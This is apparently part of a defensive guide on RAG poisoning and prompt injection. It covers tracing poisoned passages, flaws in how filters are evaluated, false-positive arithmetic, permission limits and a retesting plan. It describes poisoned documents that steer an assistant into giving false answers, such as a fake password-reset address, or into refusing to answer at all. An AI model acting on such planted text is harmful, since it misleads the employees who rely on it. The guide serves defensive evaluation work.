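Detection after an attack starts from a wrong answer the system has already given. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which takes the user's question and works down the ranked texts in batches. It has the model answer from each batch and stops when enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and separates the texts likely to be responsible from the rest.

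*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which repeats its search until no poisoned text remains in the top-k. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer to the exact characters responsible. This helps when someone has changed one sentence on a good wiki page, because the owner can remove the sentence and keep the page.

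RAGOrigin depends on someone noticing the error and reporting it honestly, but a new employee who gets a false password limit has no reason to complain. Tracing can therefore help clean up and find the account that let the text in, but it can't replace prevention.

### What 21 published tests measured

Kumar and Sahaym studied whether 21 published evaluations of these defences measure what they are supposed to, by looking for superficial clues in the planted text. In eight, the text could be confirmed to contain the target question word for word, as it does in PoisonedRAG's published code. Five others had a clue in the text's length or repetition. Two had no question in the planted text, and the remaining six had too little published information to tell.

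They then tested how much one filter relied on the question, using their own re-implementation of RAGuard, a 2025 system unrelated to the 2026 defence of the same name. They ran the filter on PoisonedRAG's planted passages, both with the question included and with it removed. They also ran a simple text search for the question on the same passages.

| Detector | Missed with the question | Missed without it | False-positive rate |
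|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | About 6% in both tests |
| Text search for the question | 0% | 88.2% | About 2% in both tests |

On the first test, a simple text search outperformed the published filter. A high detection rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a filter can recognise false content. The attacks a client should expect may also lack the clue that the search relied on. An attacker who edits the help desk's VPN page doesn't know how colleagues will phrase their questions, so the page is unlikely to contain any of those questions word for word.

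Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. Some papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a live filter needs one to decide which passages to block. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of poisoned passages at its chosen threshold. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%.

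A defence can remove nearly all the poisoned passages and still fail. On PoisonedRAG's passages, TrustRAG's published code removed 99% of the poisoned passages among the top five retrieved. But all five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter left the model with no passages at all for 84 questions. An attacker who wanted only to stop the assistant from answering would have succeeded on those 84 questions. Evaluators should count the questions that the system still answers correctly, as well as the passages it removes.

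The study is stronger evidence about tests than about products. Its main tests, including the one of RAGuard, used only 40 questions per collection, one retriever and no reranker, on collections of at most about 34,000 documents. The clues helped predict which collections would produce near-perfect scores, but their direction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. RAGuard might also perform differently when run with its original code.

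### The arithmetic of rare poison

False positives matter because almost every passage in a real corpus is genuine. If a client has 100,000 passages, ten of them poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poison with a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine poisoned passages and about 1,000 genuine ones.

- Poison caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Genuine passages blocked: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 blocked passages (0.9%) are poisoned. At two minutes per passage, a person would need about 34 hours to check them all, and one poisoned passage would still be in the corpus.

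The same filter looks much more precise in a typical research test because half of the test passages are poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 of the client's. In a test with 100 questions and ten passages each, the filter catches 450 of the 500 poisoned passages and blocks five of the 500 genuine ones, so 99% of what it blocks is poison.

For even half of the blocked passages to be poisoned, the client would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. A filter that checks only retrieved passages blocks fewer passages, but its errors still affect users. If it checks ten genuine passages per question and has an independent 1% chance of blocking each one, about 10% of questions lose at least one genuine passage. At the 6% rate in the RAGuard tests, 46% of questions do.

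A filter with these error rates is better used to choose passages for review than to delete them automatically. The team can also narrow the search, for example to pages that someone outside IT has edited in the past month. If that leaves 500 passages, including all ten poisoned ones, the filter catches nine and wrongly flags about five.

### Filtering or limiting the damage

The case for filtering is that it can prevent harm that permissions can't. For example, an assistant with no tools can still send an employee to a false password-reset address. Filtering also lets the assistant keep features that people use, and it reduces the number of attacks that reach later defences.

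Limits don't depend on recognising the attack, and they hold however many times an attacker tries. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an essay from the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, describes language models as "inherently confusable". An outsider can trick them into misusing their privileges, and the essay argues that no fix will remove that risk. It recommends reducing the risk and its impact, and says that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

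*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers, which screen the user's input, stop retrieved text from overriding the operator's instructions, and check the output. Together they cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds. These figures include instructions that users typed in directly, so they don't measure how well the defence works against poisoned documents alone. An 11.3% success rate might be acceptable for a bot that summarises IT notices, but it is far too high for one that resets accounts.

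The owner should set spending priorities according to the worst thing the assistant can do. If it can reset accounts or send private data outside the company, the owner should restrict those powers before buying a filter. If it only answers questions, the owner should spend more of the money on controlling sources and filtering. The owner can also limit what the answers contain. For example, the help desk could show the password portal's address on a fixed button and forbid the model from writing reset links, so that a planted page couldn't change the address employees click.

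### A plan for retesting

After the owner adds or changes a defence, rerunning the original marker is a useful first check, but someone may have tuned the defence to catch that exact document. A fuller retest has five parts.

1. Keep an unchanged baseline. Run the same questions on the same corpus and model with the defence off and on, with and without planted text, to get the four matched conditions. If the attack fails with the defence off, the test can't show that the defence stopped it.
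2. Use fresh test material. Someone who hasn't seen the filter's rules or training examples should write new markers, including plain pages as well as imitations of published attacks. Run a simple text search for the target questions too. If it catches as many markers as the filter does, write another set.
3. Include legitimate questions and documents. The cheapest way to estimate the false-positive rate is to run the filter over the existing corpus, where nearly everything it flags should be genuine. New and specialist pages need separate counts, because an average over old pages can hide a filter that blocks most new ones. The team should also record refusals, wrong answers and delays.
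4. State the threshold in advance. The owner writes down the filter's setting and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, such as at least 90% of markers caught and at most 0.1% of genuine passages blocked. If the filter catches 45 of 50 independent markers, the observed rate is exactly 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%. A client who needs firm evidence of 90% needs more markers or a better result.
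5. Repeat the test after changes. A new language model may respond differently to the same text, while a new embedding model, chunk size, reranker or large import can change which passages the filter sees and how it scores them. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, one filter with a threshold meant to block 1% of clean passages blocked 10.3% of them.

The retest should also cover what happens when a defence is slow or unavailable. The team can pause the checker in staging and submit a marker. If the marker appears in answers before the checker restarts, the system lets unchecked content through when the checker is unavailable.

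To check the limits on tools, the team repeats its permission tests with the dummy HR record and the disabled reset tool whenever someone adds a tool, changes a role or connects a new source.
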